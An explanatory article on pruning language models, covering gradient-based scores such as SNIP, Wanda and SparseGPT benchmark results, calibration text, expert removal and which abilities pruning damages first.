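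Some of this success came from weak baselines. When Frankle and colleagues repeated the VGG experiment, their pruned network reached 92.1% accuracy, close to the 92.0% that Lee and colleagues had reported, but their unpruned network reached 93.6% instead of 91.7%. Pruning therefore lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, rather than raising it by 0.3 as in the original experiment. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos, SNIP at 80% sparsity lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 71.2%.

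### Scoring a trained language model

To use SNIP on a language model, a researcher needs pairs of prompts and responses. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, define the loss for each pair as

loss = −log *p*(response given prompt)

so the loss is low when the model finds the response likely. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −*w*. If the loss kept changing at its current rate all the way, the result would be

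change in loss ≈ −*w* × *g*

The sign of *w* × *g* indicates whether the weight was helping or hindering the model in producing the response. If *w* × *g* is −0.2, zeroing the weight raises the loss by about 0.2, which makes the response about 18% less probable (e to the power −0.2 is 0.82), so the weight was helping. If it is +0.2, the response becomes about 22% more probable without the weight.

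Wei and colleagues use the absolute score, which measures how much a weight matters but not in which direction. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the sign because they wanted to remove only the weights that help a model write harmful responses. Removing weights with large positive scores would have made those responses more likely. They use absolute scores for the general abilities they wanted to preserve, which makes sense because a change in either direction could disturb those abilities.

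The sign also affects what happens when a researcher averages over several texts. Suppose that a weight of 0.5 has a gradient of +0.4 on one text and −0.4 on another, so that *w* × *g* is +0.2 on the first and −0.2 on the second. There are three ways to combine the two:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average the signed scores (Orgad and colleagues) | (0.2 − 0.2) / 2 | 0 |
| Average first, then take the absolute value (Lee and colleagues) | absolute value of (0.2 − 0.2) / 2 | 0 |
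| Take absolute values first, then average (Wei and colleagues) | (0.2 + 0.2) / 2 | 0.2 |

Removing this weight would make the first response more likely and the second less likely, while the average loss would barely move. A score of 0 is therefore a fair measure of whether the weight supports the whole set of responses, but a misleading measure of whether the model uses the weight at all. The signed average takes less computation because it needs only one gradient, that of the average loss, while the average of absolute scores needs a separate gradient for every text. Even the average of absolute scores can miss some of a weight's effects, because the gradient for one text adds up effects from all the tokens in the response, and these can cancel before the absolute value is taken.

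### Zero gradient, large cost

SNIP's biggest weakness on trained models is that a weight can have a score of zero and still be essential. Suppose that the loss depends on one weight as

loss = (*h*/2) × (*w* − *m*)²

where *m* is the weight's best value and *h* is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side. The gradient is *h* × (*w* − *m*). If training has brought the weight to exactly *m*, the gradient is 0 and so is the score. But zeroing the weight raises the loss by (*h*/2) × *m*². With *h* = 2 and *m* = 3, that's an increase of 9.

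A weight close to its best value is hardly better off. At *w* = 3.1 the gradient is 0.2 and *w* × *g* is 0.62, so SNIP predicts that removing the weight will lower the loss by 0.62. It actually raises the loss by 8.99. A more complete estimate adds a term for the curvature:

change in loss ≈ −*w* × *g* + (*h*/2) × *w*²

Here the two terms add up to −0.62 + 9.61 = 8.99, which is exact because the example is a parabola. SNIP keeps only the first term. In Optimal Brain Damage, Le Cun and colleagues kept only the second, assuming that training had brought the gradient to zero.

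If that assumption held exactly, SNIP would be useless on trained models. Van der Ouderaa, Nagel and colleagues (2023), in *The LLM Surgeon*, point out that the gradient may not vanish in practice. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, explain that people often stop training early, or add randomness to it, to keep a network from memorising its examples. Training also lowers the average loss over a huge mixture of text, so the gradients on any one kind of response needn't cancel out. Orgad and colleagues score weights on harmful responses collected from jailbroken versions of their models. The intact models would normally avoid such responses, so their gradients on these responses are probably far from zero.

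Averaging absolute scores text by text gives some further protection. The weight in the table could be at its best value for the two texts together, since its average gradient is 0, but it still scores 0.2. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues estimate curvature from products of gradients on individual texts instead of calculating it directly. For a single weight, this means averaging its squared gradient. In the example that average is 0.16, so the curvature term gives an estimated increase in loss of 0.16/2 × 0.5² = 0.02 if the weight is removed. Weights whose gradients vary a lot between texts therefore tend to rank high on both the SNIP score and the curvature term, although the sizes of the two numbers aren't comparable.

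Removing weights in small steps also helps. Laurent and colleagues pruned three image classifiers in up to 140 rounds, recalculating the scores each time. Using many rounds drastically reduced the damage to the training loss, and *w* × *g* preserved the loss about as well as the estimate that includes curvature. Both preserved it better than magnitude pruning. After further training, though, the criteria that had preserved the loss best didn't necessarily give the most accurate networks.

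### How SNIP differs from Wanda

The gradient of a weight at one token is its input multiplied by the gradient of its output. SNIP's score at one token is therefore

size of the weight × size of the input × size of the output's gradient

For a single token, SNIP scores a weight by multiplying the weight, its input, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the output it feeds into, then taking the absolute value. The first two factors make up Wanda's score for that token, and the third measures how much the loss depends on that output. Suppose one weight adds 9 to an output whose gradient is 0.001, and another adds 0.5 to an output whose gradient is 0.4. Wanda scores the first weight 18 times higher. SNIP gives them 0.009 and 0.2, so the second scores about 22 times higher, because the first weight's large effect on its own layer barely changes the loss.

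The third factor is the same for every weight in a row, so for a single token SNIP and Wanda rank the weights within a row identically. With many tokens the rankings can differ, because Wanda adds up squared inputs, while the gradient adds up signed products that can cancel and gives more weight to tokens where the output affects the loss more. Like Wanda, SNIP doesn't account for how removing one weight changes the effect of removing another.

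SNIP needs more computation and preparation than Wanda, which requires only forward passes over ordinary text. SNIP also requires a backward pass, with memory for a gradient for every weight, and someone has to choose the responses. That choice affects the scores, since a weight that helps a model refuse a request may hinder it from answering the same request. Wei and colleagues prepared one set of complete refusals and another containing only the opening judgement, such as an apology. They also adapted Wanda by measuring activations only on the response, so its scores depend on the chosen response too.

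### Gradient-based scores since 2023

Several methods have added gradients back into the pruning of language models for compression. Das, Ranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Size*, add a gradient term to Wanda's score:

α × |*w*| × (norm of the weight's gradients across texts) + |*w*| × (norm of the input)

The constant α compensates for gradients being much smaller than activations, and Das and colleagues choose its value on held-out data. Taking the norm across texts keeps gradients of opposite sign from cancelling, as Wei and colleagues' score also does. Das and colleagues report clear improvements over Wanda, with a relative gain of up to 11% on coding tasks. Their theoretical argument supports the formula only loosely. It leads to the squared Wanda score minus *w* × *g*, with the sign intact, and they switched to the version above because it worked better in experiments. If the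 norm is the L2 norm, the gradient term on its own ranks weights in the same order as Le Cun and colleagues' score, with squared gradients in place of the curvature. That may explain why the term works on models whose average gradient is small.

*Pruner-Zero* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer search to find a scoring formula. The search combines weights, gradients and activations using 17 mathematical operations, tests each candidate by pruning a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model and measuring its perplexity on WikiText, and builds new candidates from the best ones. The best formula it found was the weight squared times the size of its gradient, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This formula doesn't use activations, and it gives a weight's size more influence than SNIP does, because doubling the weight quadruples the score. The search selected for low perplexity on WikiText, so the formula's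 results on other tasks are better evidence that it works in general.

Van der Ouderaa and colleagues return to scoring weights by the curvature of the loss. For each weight matrix they build one table from its inputs, much like SparseGPT's, and another from the gradients of the loss with respect to its outputs. If every output affected the loss equally and independently, the second table would not change the ranking of weights, which would match SparseGPT's. They also set a single threshold for the whole model, so sensitive layers lose fewer weights. They removed 20–30% of LLaMA-2-7B this way, as whole rows and columns, with a negligible loss in performance.

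Most recent work uses gradients for structured pruning, where a method has to score whole heads or neurons:

- *From Local to Global* (2025) adds up the first-order scores of all the weights in each structure. It removes structures over several rounds and recalculates the scores on the pruned model each time. Ranking everything together worked poorly because attention and MLP parts are built so differently, so it rescales their scores first.
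- *TriSP* (2026) combines weight size, activations and gradients into one score for each head or neuron, and standardises the scores across layers before applying a single threshold.
- *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) tackles the cost. It estimates importance from small low-rank matrices instead of full gradients, which halves the memory needed and cuts the computation for scoring by over 96%, with similar accuracy. At 50% sparsity, Mistral-7B kept 89.7% of its original zero-shot performance, compared with 78.9% for magnitude pruning.

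Scoring weights by the final loss isn't always better than preserving each layer's outputs. Afriat and colleagues got mixed results for language models and found larger gaps between the two methods in image classifiers. At 60% sparsity, the small transformer DeiT-Tiny had 62.3% accuracy with their curvature-based loss estimate and 54.2% with layer outputs. At 50% sparsity, the convolutional network ResNet-50 did better with layer outputs, reaching 76.6% accuracy compared with 50.9% for the loss estimate.

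### Shuffling the chosen weights

Lee and colleagues believed that SNIP finds the connections a task needs. As evidence, they scored a digit classifier's weights using images of a single digit. The first-layer weights that survived pruning, laid out as an image, traced the shape of that digit.

Frankle and colleagues tested this belief. They pruned untrained image classifiers with SNIP, then randomly shuffled the positions of the surviving weights within each layer, keeping the number of weights in each layer the same. After training, the shuffled networks were as accurate as the originals or better. Giving the surviving weights new random starting values made no difference. But when they kept the lowest-scoring weights instead of the highest, accuracy fell. The scores therefore contained useful information about how many weights each layer should keep, but little about which ones.

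Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found the same with shuffling. They also computed SNIP's scores on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. These networks did as well as those pruned with real data. Finally, they chose weights at random without scoring them, using simple rules for how many to keep in each layer. On CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, a VGG network pruned this way reached 93.77%, compared with 93.65% for SNIP. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, suggest that networks tolerate shuffling because it barely changes the distribution of the surviving weights' values within a layer.

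Even in the digit classifier, shuffling hurt SNIP only at the higher sparsities Frankle and colleagues tried. The scores did reflect the digit shapes, but at lower sparsities the network could learn the task without that pattern, because an untrained network can learn to use whichever connections it has.

Individual weights matter more after training. When Frankle and colleagues applied SNIP to trained classifiers and then retrained them, shuffling the positions of the kept weights reduced accuracy clearly in one network, slightly in another and hardly at all in a third. Magnitude pruning was more sensitive to shuffling. On a small ResNet, it matched the unpruned network's accuracy up to 73.8% sparsity, but only up to 49% with the positions shuffled. Before training, the problem may be the scores themselves. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket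 Search* (2025) describes a method that searches for weights to keep at or near the start of training. On CIFAR-10, its choices clearly beat shuffled versions, so there were better individual weights to find.

The shuffling results don't show that SNIP's choices are arbitrary in language models pruned without retraining, because the remaining weights in those models can't adjust to make up for the lost ones. They do show that a pruned model can perform well, and its remaining weights can form a suggestive pattern, without those particular weights being special. To claim that high-scoring weights support an ability, a researcher should also remove the same number of other weights of similar size from the same layers and compare the damage. Orgad and colleagues ran a version of this check with random weights of matching size and with the next-highest-scoring weights, and removing neither set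 reproduced their effect.

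## How many weights can be removed before a model gets worse?

Wanda and SparseGPT could each zero half the weights in a 2023 language model with 65 or 70 billion weights and leave its average score on simple multiple-choice tests almost unchanged. Scores fell more for smaller models, and seem to fall more for newer ones as well. Perplexity and harder tests also show damage that the simple tests do not.

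### Half the weights of a 2023 model

Sun and colleagues pruned seven of Meta's models and averaged their accuracy (in %) over the seven zero-shot tasks described earlier:

| Model | Intact | Magnitude, 50% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 59.99 | 46.94 | 54.94 | 54.21 | 48.53 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.59 | 47.61 | 58.61 | 59.33 | 52.30 |
| LLaMA-30B | 65.38 | 53.83 | 63.09 | 63.60 | 59.21 |
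| LLaMA-65B | 66.97 | 62.74 | 66.30 | 66.67 | 62.84 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 59.71 | 51.14 | 56.24 | 56.24 | 48.75 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 63.03 | 52.85 | 60.72 | 60.83 | 55.03 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 67.08 | 60.93 | 67.28 | 67.03 | 64.14 |

Removing half the weights with Wanda lowers accuracy less in larger models, by 5.8 points for LLaMA-7B but only 0.3 for LLaMA-65B. With the 2:4 pattern, the drop also shrinks with model size, from 11.5 points to 4.1, but even the largest models still clearly lose accuracy.

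These averages make the losses look smaller than they are. Three of the seven tasks offer two answers and the other four usually offer four, so guessing would score about 36%. LLaMA-7B scored 24 points above that level before pruning and 18.5 points above it afterwards, so it lost about a quarter of its margin over guessing. With the 2:4 pattern it lost almost half. The smallest differences in the table mean little. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, LLaMA-65B rose from 69.68% to 71.48% after Wanda removed half its weights, a gain of five right answers out of 277.

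The size trend also disappears if we look at perplexity. At 50% sparsity, Wanda raised perplexity on WikiText by 28% for LLaMA-7B (5.68 to 7.26), LLaMA-65B (3.56 to 4.57) and LLaMA-2-70B (3.12 to 3.98). The other four models' perplexity rose by 10–25%, with no clear relation to size. A 28% rise means that the model gives the actual next token about 22% less probability, on a geometric average. The largest models got worse at predicting text, but they still ranked the right answers first about as often as before.

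Pruning lowers accuracy more on harder questions. On MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt, removing half the weights with Wanda lowered LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 52.08% to 39.27%. The loss was 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 on the seven simple tasks. LLaMA-2-13B fell from 61.69% to 55.01%, so the larger model again lost less.

How many weights can be removed depends on having a suitable importance score. Sun and colleagues also tried SNIP on LLaMA-7B, using the model's ordinary text-prediction loss. Removing 50% of the weights this way raised perplexity to 231, and a day of fine-tuning only brought it down to 102. At least in the version they tested, SNIP is poor at identifying which weights a whole model can do without.

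### A pruned large model or an intact small one?

Someone with limited memory could use a smaller model instead of pruning a larger one. With half its weights removed, LLaMA-65B scored 66.67% on the seven tasks, while the intact LLaMA-30B scored 65.38%. On MMLU, LLaMA-2-13B with half its weights removed beat the intact LLaMA-2-7B by about three points. With the 2:4 pattern, however, LLaMA-65B scored only 62.84% on the seven tasks, below the intact LLaMA-30B.

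These comparisons count only the nonzero weights and ignore the space needed to store their positions. In Macko and Boža's format, a half-pruned model needs 62.5% of its original memory. The pruned LLaMA-65B therefore takes as much space as an intact model with about 41 billion weights, which makes its lead over LLaMA-30B less impressive.

### What happens past 50%

The first 30% or so of the weights cost almost nothing. OPT-13B had a perplexity of 10.13 when intact, 10.09 after Wanda removed 30% of its weights, 10.63 at 40% and 11.42 at 50%. Beyond that, the damage grows quickly. These are the perplexities that Sun and colleagues measured for Wanda:

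| Sparsity | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.68 | 3.56 | 3.12 |
| 50% | 7.26 | 4.57 | 3.98 |
| 60% | 10.66 | 5.83 | 4.98 |
| 80% | about 5,000 | about 2,000 | about 100 |

With 70% of its weights removed, LLaMA-7B already had a perplexity of 84.50. SparseGPT does better even at 80%, with perplexities of 33 for LLaMA-65B and 26 for LLaMA-2-70B, but the unpruned LLaMA-7B has a perplexity below 6. Sun and colleagues concluded that when this many weights are removed, a small unpruned model may be the better choice.

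Task accuracy falls in a similar way. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, tested Llama 2-Chat 7B on nine tasks, including maths word problems and reading comprehension, with worked examples in the prompt. The intact model averaged 45.4%. Pruning with Wanda lowered the average to 36.6% at 50% sparsity and 12.8% at 70%. At 70%, the model scored zero on a set of three-choice questions, where guessing would score about a third, probably because it had stopped giving its answers in the expected form.

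### Do newer models lose more?

Limited evidence suggests that removing the same share of weights harms some models more than others of similar size. *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning* (Kurz, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct, and the model's perplexity on English web text rose 62%, from 10.2 to 16.5. For Aya 23 8B, a model built for many languages, the rise was 46%. Sun and colleagues found a rise of only 25% for LLaMA-2-7B, which is almost the same size. The results aren't directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and LLaMA-2-7B had no instruction training.

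Pruning harms very small models more. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) measured a perplexity of 17.7 for the intact Llama 3.2 1B. Wanda raised it to 20.9 at 30% sparsity and 53.1 at 50%, while magnitude pruning raised it to 2,583 at 50%. Ilin and Richtárik found that Llama 3.2 1B still averages 54.22% on the seven simple tasks after Wanda removes half its weights, 18 points above guessing. A model can therefore score well above guessing on multiple-choice questions even when its next-token predictions have become much worse.

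Borobia and colleagues write that Wanda consistently beats magnitude pruning at the same sparsity, but their own results for Gemma 3 1B contradict this:

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.2 | 64.2 |
| 20% | 93.8 | 286 |
| 30% | 333 | 822 |
| 40% | 4,472 | 9,315 |
| 50% | over 1,000,000 | 34,020 |

Wanda does better only at 50% and above, where both versions of the model are useless. The measurements may also be faulty, because a perplexity of 64.2 is very high for an intact model. The intact Gemma 2 2B scored 410 in the same tests, which Borobia and colleagues call anomalous and attribute to a likely mismatch in context length. The Gemma results are therefore weak evidence against Wanda, and they don't support it.

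In *The Sparsity Whisperer*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) pruned models with up to 405 billion weights. Their methods score weights by how much their inputs vary between tokens, instead of by how large the inputs are. On Llama 2, their best method beat SparseGPT at every sparsity they tested from 50% to 75%, with larger gains at higher sparsity. But SparseGPT does a lot of damage to some recent models. Kurz and colleagues found that at 50% sparsity it raised the perplexity of Llama 3 8B Instruct on English web text from 10.2 to 14.9. Kong and colleagues calibrated on one part of WikiText and measured perplexity on another, so all their perplexities are probably lower than they would be on unfamiliar text.

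### Which text to calibrate on

Bandari and colleagues pruned Llama 2-Chat 7B to 50% sparsity with Wanda using many different calibration texts, and averaged accuracy over their nine tasks:

| Calibration text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 45.4% |
| SVAMP (maths word problems with answers) | 38.7% |
| The Pile (a varied training collection) | 38.2% |
| C4 | 36.6% |
| Random letters and digits | 27.8% |
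| Ellipses | 22.4% |
| One maths question per passage, then padding | 20.5% |

Pruning with any of the sensible texts leaves the model at least 6.7 points below where it started, and the scores are within about two points of one another. Nonsense text roughly doubles the loss or worse. Wanda relies on the typical size of each input, and a passage made of dots or padding tokens gives it the wrong sizes. Even a maths question doesn't help if padding fills the rest of the passage.

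Calibrating on a task didn't reliably preserve performance on that task. The model scored 28.3% on SVAMP after calibration on SVAMP and 28.8% after calibration on the Pile.

The nine-task average also hides some damage because it includes tests that the model did badly on before pruning. Llama 2-Chat 7B scored 51.2% on WinoGrande, where random guessing between the two options would score about 50%, so pruning had little room to lower the score. It stayed close to 51.2% with every calibration text, including ellipses. The model also solved only 5.8% of GSM8K's maths problems before pruning, so a fall to 4.6% barely moves the average.

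Most calibration texts are in English, although many people use these models in other languages. Kurz and colleagues calibrated on seven languages separately, pruned half the weights each time, and tested every pruned model in each language. Calibrating in the test language always gave the lowest perplexity, sometimes by a wide margin. Before pruning, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 11.6 on Swahili. After pruning with SparseGPT, its perplexity was 16.1 with Swahili calibration and 33.6 with English calibration.

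Task scores followed the calibration language much less closely. Calibrating in the test's own language gave the best accuracy in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23. On Belebele, a reading test in many languages, the unpruned Llama 3 8B got 72.2% of the Spanish questions right. After pruning with Wanda, it got 55.1% with Spanish calibration and 57.3% with German. With SparseGPT, the Spanish score varied far more, from 35.2% with Chinese calibration to 58.8% with Spanish. Mixing all seven languages while keeping the total amount of text the same gave 59.7%, so a mixture may be safer than a single language, though some two-language mixtures did badly.

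Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibrating in one language protects what is specific to that language, while pruning still damages the knowledge and reasoning that all the languages share. That would explain why perplexity recovers and task scores don't. But some of the scores are hard to trust. The intact Llama 3 8B got only 42.1% on the English Belebele questions, while the versions pruned by Wanda got 67–70%. Removing half the weights is unlikely to have improved the model's reading comprehension. More likely, something in the format of the test lowered the intact model's score.

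### Repairing the weights that remain

Some of the damage comes from the surviving weights, whose values no longer suit a network with half its connections missing. Sun and colleagues kept the pruned weights in LLaMA-7B at zero and trained the model further on C4. At 50% sparsity, training only a small add-on of about 0.06% extra weights for twelve hours on one GPU raised accuracy on the seven tasks from 54.21% to 56.53%. Training all the remaining weights for three days on four GPUs raised it to 58.15%, within two points of the intact model. Perplexity fell from 7.26 to 5.98. The 2:4 model, which had lost more accuracy, gained more, from 48.53% to 56.19%.

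The rescaling that Zimmer and colleagues report needs no training, adds less than 1% to the computation and has no settings to tune. But perplexity can still be clearly worse than the intact model's after an improvement of 18–50%. An 18% cut would take LLaMA-7B at 60% sparsity from 10.66 to about 8.7, compared with 5.68 for the intact model. At higher sparsities, the gap is too large for any such correction to close.

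### Removing whole neurons and layers

To avoid the storage and speed problems of scattered zeros, companies often remove whole components instead. Without further training, this does much more harm than zeroing individual weights. When Sun and colleagues removed the 10% of LLaMA-7B's neurons whose squared outputs were smallest on average, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 16.43. Removing 20% raised it to 98. Zeroing half of the model's individual weights with Wanda does less damage than removing a tenth of its neurons this way.

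That is why structured pruning usually comes with *distillation*, which trains the pruned model to match the original's output probabilities, as Kinas and colleagues did with their Polish model. They considered ten ways of pruning the original, which had 11 billion weights, and chose one that removed 10 of the 50 layers and about a fifth of the neurons in each remaining MLP. Removing a similar number of weights from the MLPs alone made distillation unstable. Each candidate took two to three days to distil on 16 high-end GPUs, and the whole search took about three weeks.

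The final model kept 94.7% of the original's score on a Polish leaderboard but only 80.8% on machine translation, so the overall figure of 90% is an average of uneven losses. That figure also reflects the instruction training and reinforcement learning that followed distillation, so it doesn't measure the effect of pruning alone. Still, the model scored 62.5 on the leaderboard, well above general-purpose models of similar size such as Qwen3-8B, which scored 55.8.

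The damage from removing neurons depends on which layers they come from as well as how many are removed. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent remove neurons from a maths model with 1.5 billion weights. The agent found sets of 12.5–15% of the MLP neurons that could be removed while lowering the target score by at most 0.01. Removing the same percentage from every layer lowered the score by more than 0.01 at every percentage they tried.

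Koltcov and colleagues' target score was BLEU, which counts matching runs of symbols between the model's answer and a reference answer. In a separate experiment, the agent changed less than 0.01% of the weights and raised BLEU by up to 2.5 times on one type of equation, but the model didn't solve any more of them correctly. The change only made it write its answers in the reference's notation. A stable BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that a pruned model can still do maths, and they found that fewer solutions were correct after the agent's largest removal.

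### Removing experts

Many recent open models are *mixtures of experts*. Each layer has a pool of small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP, and a router sends each token through a few of them. Deleting experts makes the model smaller without requiring a special storage format. Jha (2026) tried this in *Half the Experts, All the Code* on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. Both models use eight experts per token.

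The method that worked best on the Qwen model scores each expert by the average size of its output, multiplied by the weight that the router gives it. Jha calibrated on a mixture of 70% coding and 30% general text, and measured how many Python problems from two test sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the model solved on its first attempt:

| Experts kept | Weights | Perplexity, code | Perplexity, chat | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
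|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36.0 billion | 5.38 | 5.20 | 89.0% | 77.2% |
| 75% | 27.0 billion | 5.42 | 5.80 | 89.0% | 75.9% |
| 50% | 19.0 billion | 5.49 | 12.00 | 89.6% | 72.8% |
| 37.5% | 15.0 billion | 5.89 | 30.99 | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 10.9 billion | 5.45 | 30.92 | 78.7% | 65.9% |

With half its experts removed, the model did as well as before on HumanEval+ but lost 4.5 points on MBPP+, a drop too large to be chance. Its perplexity on general chat more than doubled. The model had lost much of its ability outside coding, so testing it only on code would wrongly suggest that half of it was redundant. Jha considers this an intended tradeoff for a coding assistant, and mentions work by He and colleagues in which pruning experts from a general model ruined its performance on tasks that require writing text or code.

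Perplexity is a misleading measure of coding ability, even when it is calculated on code. The model with 25% of its experts has lower perplexity on code than the one with 37.5%, but scores seven points lower on HumanEval+. Jha also found a pruned model that had lower perplexity than the intact one but a pass rate 58 points lower. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of existing text, so it doesn't test whether the model can write a working function.

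The best way of choosing experts differs between models. On the Gemma model, ranking experts by how much of the router's weight they receive beat the method in the table by 12.8 points. On the Qwen model, that ranking was 2.4 points worse, and its results collapsed when Jha removed more experts. Similarly, when single weights were removed, Wanda's advantage on LLaMA didn't guarantee one on Gemma. Researchers are also moving to harder tests. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) covers models of over 100 billion weights and includes SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that a model works through as an agent, which is much closer to how people now use these models than a multiple-choice quiz is.

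Jha also compared pruning with *quantization*, which keeps every weight but stores it in fewer bits. At the same memory size, the full Qwen model did at least as well as the pruned one when it had 3 or more bits per weight, and it was clearly better on MBPP+. Pruning did better only at around 13 GB, where the full model had to drop to 2 bits per weight. Even there, letting the models run their code and correct it once eliminated the loss from 2-bit storage. For most people who want a smaller model, quantization is a better option than pruning.

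## Which abilities does pruning damage first?

In the most studied models, pruning damages the recall of specific facts before the ability to use information in the prompt. Long chains of reasoning also fail early, though sometimes only because the pruned model never stops to give its answer. How early an ability seems to fail depends partly on how researchers score it.

### Trained facts and examples in the prompt

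In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) compared fact recall, which is answering from what the model saw in training, with in-context learning, which is using information that appears only in the prompt. They pruned four models (OPT-13B, OPT-30B, LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B) with SparseGPT. For each task, they looked for the highest sparsity at which the four models' average accuracy stayed within 5% of its original value. If the intact models averaged 60%, for example, the pruned ones had to average at least 57%.

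To test fact recall, they asked trivia questions without any supporting text and counted an answer only if it matched the reference exactly.

To test in-context learning, the researchers used tasks where background knowledge is useless. Each prompt listed 32 examples, each a set of four whole numbers between −10 and 10 with a label, such as 0 or 1. The model then had to label a new set of numbers. The researchers drew the labeling rule at random for every prompt. For example, the label could depend on which side of a random boundary the four numbers fall when treated as a point. The model couldn't have learned the rule in training, so it had to work it out from the examples.

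They also tested cases in between, where the prompt contained a passage with the answer. In one of these, the passage gave a false answer, and the model had to follow the passage.

| Task | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity within the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, no passage | Training | 30% |
| WebQuestions, no passage | Training | 40% |
| TriviaQA with a passage | Passage or training | 50% |
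| NaturalQuestions with a passage | Passage or training | 60% |
| DissentQA, made-up answer | Passage only | 70% |
| Linear rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Small neural network as the rule | Examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Decision tree as the rule | Examples in the prompt | 70% |

At 60% sparsity, the models were clearly worse at predicting text. LLaMA-13B's perplexity on web text rose from 6.6 to 10.0. But on average, the four models still labelled the numbers almost as well as before.

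Pruning also damaged factual recall first in two other set-ups. The gap was smaller with Wanda, where the limits were 30% for trivia and 50% for the linear rule. With SparseGPT on two versions of Pythia-12B, the limits were 20% for trivia and 50% for the linear rule.

### Why might facts go first?

Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights to store more independent facts, but can learn from examples in any prompt using a fairly small set of weights. Knowing the capital of France doesn't help with the capital of Peru, so each fact needs some storage of its own, while the same procedure for comparing a new case with earlier examples can work for every prompt.

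Their results for small unpruned models support this. Meta trained all the OPT models on the same amount of text, so they differ mainly in size. Going from 30 billion weights to 13 billion lowered accuracy on trivia questions without a passage by more than 5%. With a passage, even the 6.7-billion-weight model stayed within 5% of the largest. Since these models weren't pruned, the difference between the two tasks isn't just a side effect of SparseGPT.

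Another possible explanation for the gap after pruning is that the labelling tasks were so easy that even a badly damaged model could do them. To check, Jin and colleagues used eight numbers per example instead of four. The models then tolerated 80% sparsity, more than on the easier version. With 16 numbers, even the intact models did little better than guessing.

The odd result for eight numbers points to a problem with the 5% limit. Guessing between two labels scores 50%, so accuracy on labelling tasks has less room to fall. If an intact model scores 80%, the limit lets it drop to 76%, a loss of 4 of its 30 points above guessing, or 13% of its skill. Guessing on trivia questions scores almost nothing, so there the same limit allows a loss of only about 5% of the model's skill. The limit is therefore looser for labelling tasks, especially when the intact model scores barely above guessing.

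This can't explain the results for questions with a passage, because those questions also require an exact answer, and the models tolerated more pruning on them too. But forgetting may help with the made-up answers. After pruning, OPT-30B's accuracy on them rose by up to 9.7%, possibly because the real answers in its weights no longer interfered. Losing facts may therefore explain part of the 70% limit.

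Calibration data might also contribute. SparseGPT and Wanda preserve each layer's behaviour on a small sample of text. Nearly every passage in the sample requires the model to use earlier words, but the sample mentions only a tiny fraction of the facts in a trivia test. These methods do little to protect weights that the model doesn't use on the sample. This can't be the whole explanation either, because the small OPT models showed the same gap without calibration.

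### Evidence since 2023

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, found a similar split in OLMo-2 7B with a different kind of removal. They split each MLP matrix into many components, each a pattern across the whole matrix rather than a single weight. They ranked the components by curvature, meaning how steeply the model's loss rises when the weights move in a component's direction, and removed those with the lowest curvature. Like the LLM Surgeon, their method estimates curvature from a layer's inputs and the gradients of its outputs, using about 20 million tokens.

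The edited model recited far less of its training text. It also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts without a passage. It could still answer questions from a passage and reason logically, and it improved on some logic tasks.

Loss curvature may also help explain why ordinary pruning damages some facts first. A memorised passage makes the loss very sensitive to certain changes in the weights, but each passage is sensitive to different changes. Curvature measures this sensitivity. Suppose one direction in the weights has a curvature of 50 on one passage in a thousand and zero on the rest, so its average is 0.05. Another direction has a curvature of 1 on every passage, so its average is 1. A method that ranks directions by their average removes the first, and the model loses the one passage that needed it. Wanda and SparseGPT also average over many tokens, so they may remove weights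 that rarely used facts depend on. If so, these facts are lost first because few texts need each one, not because facts take up a lot of space.

Other recent results fit less well. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion weights and fitted a curve to their scores:

score after pruning = intact score × *P* × (1 − share removed)^α

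A larger α means a steeper fall, and *P* corrects for how the curve starts. The fits gave an α of 0.22 for reasoning tests and 2.42 for question answering. With the fitted values of *P*, a model that has lost half its weights keeps about 82% of its reasoning score but only 27% of its question-answering score. These fits combine SparseGPT with methods that remove whole layers or make layers narrower, so the losses are larger than SparseGPT alone would cause.

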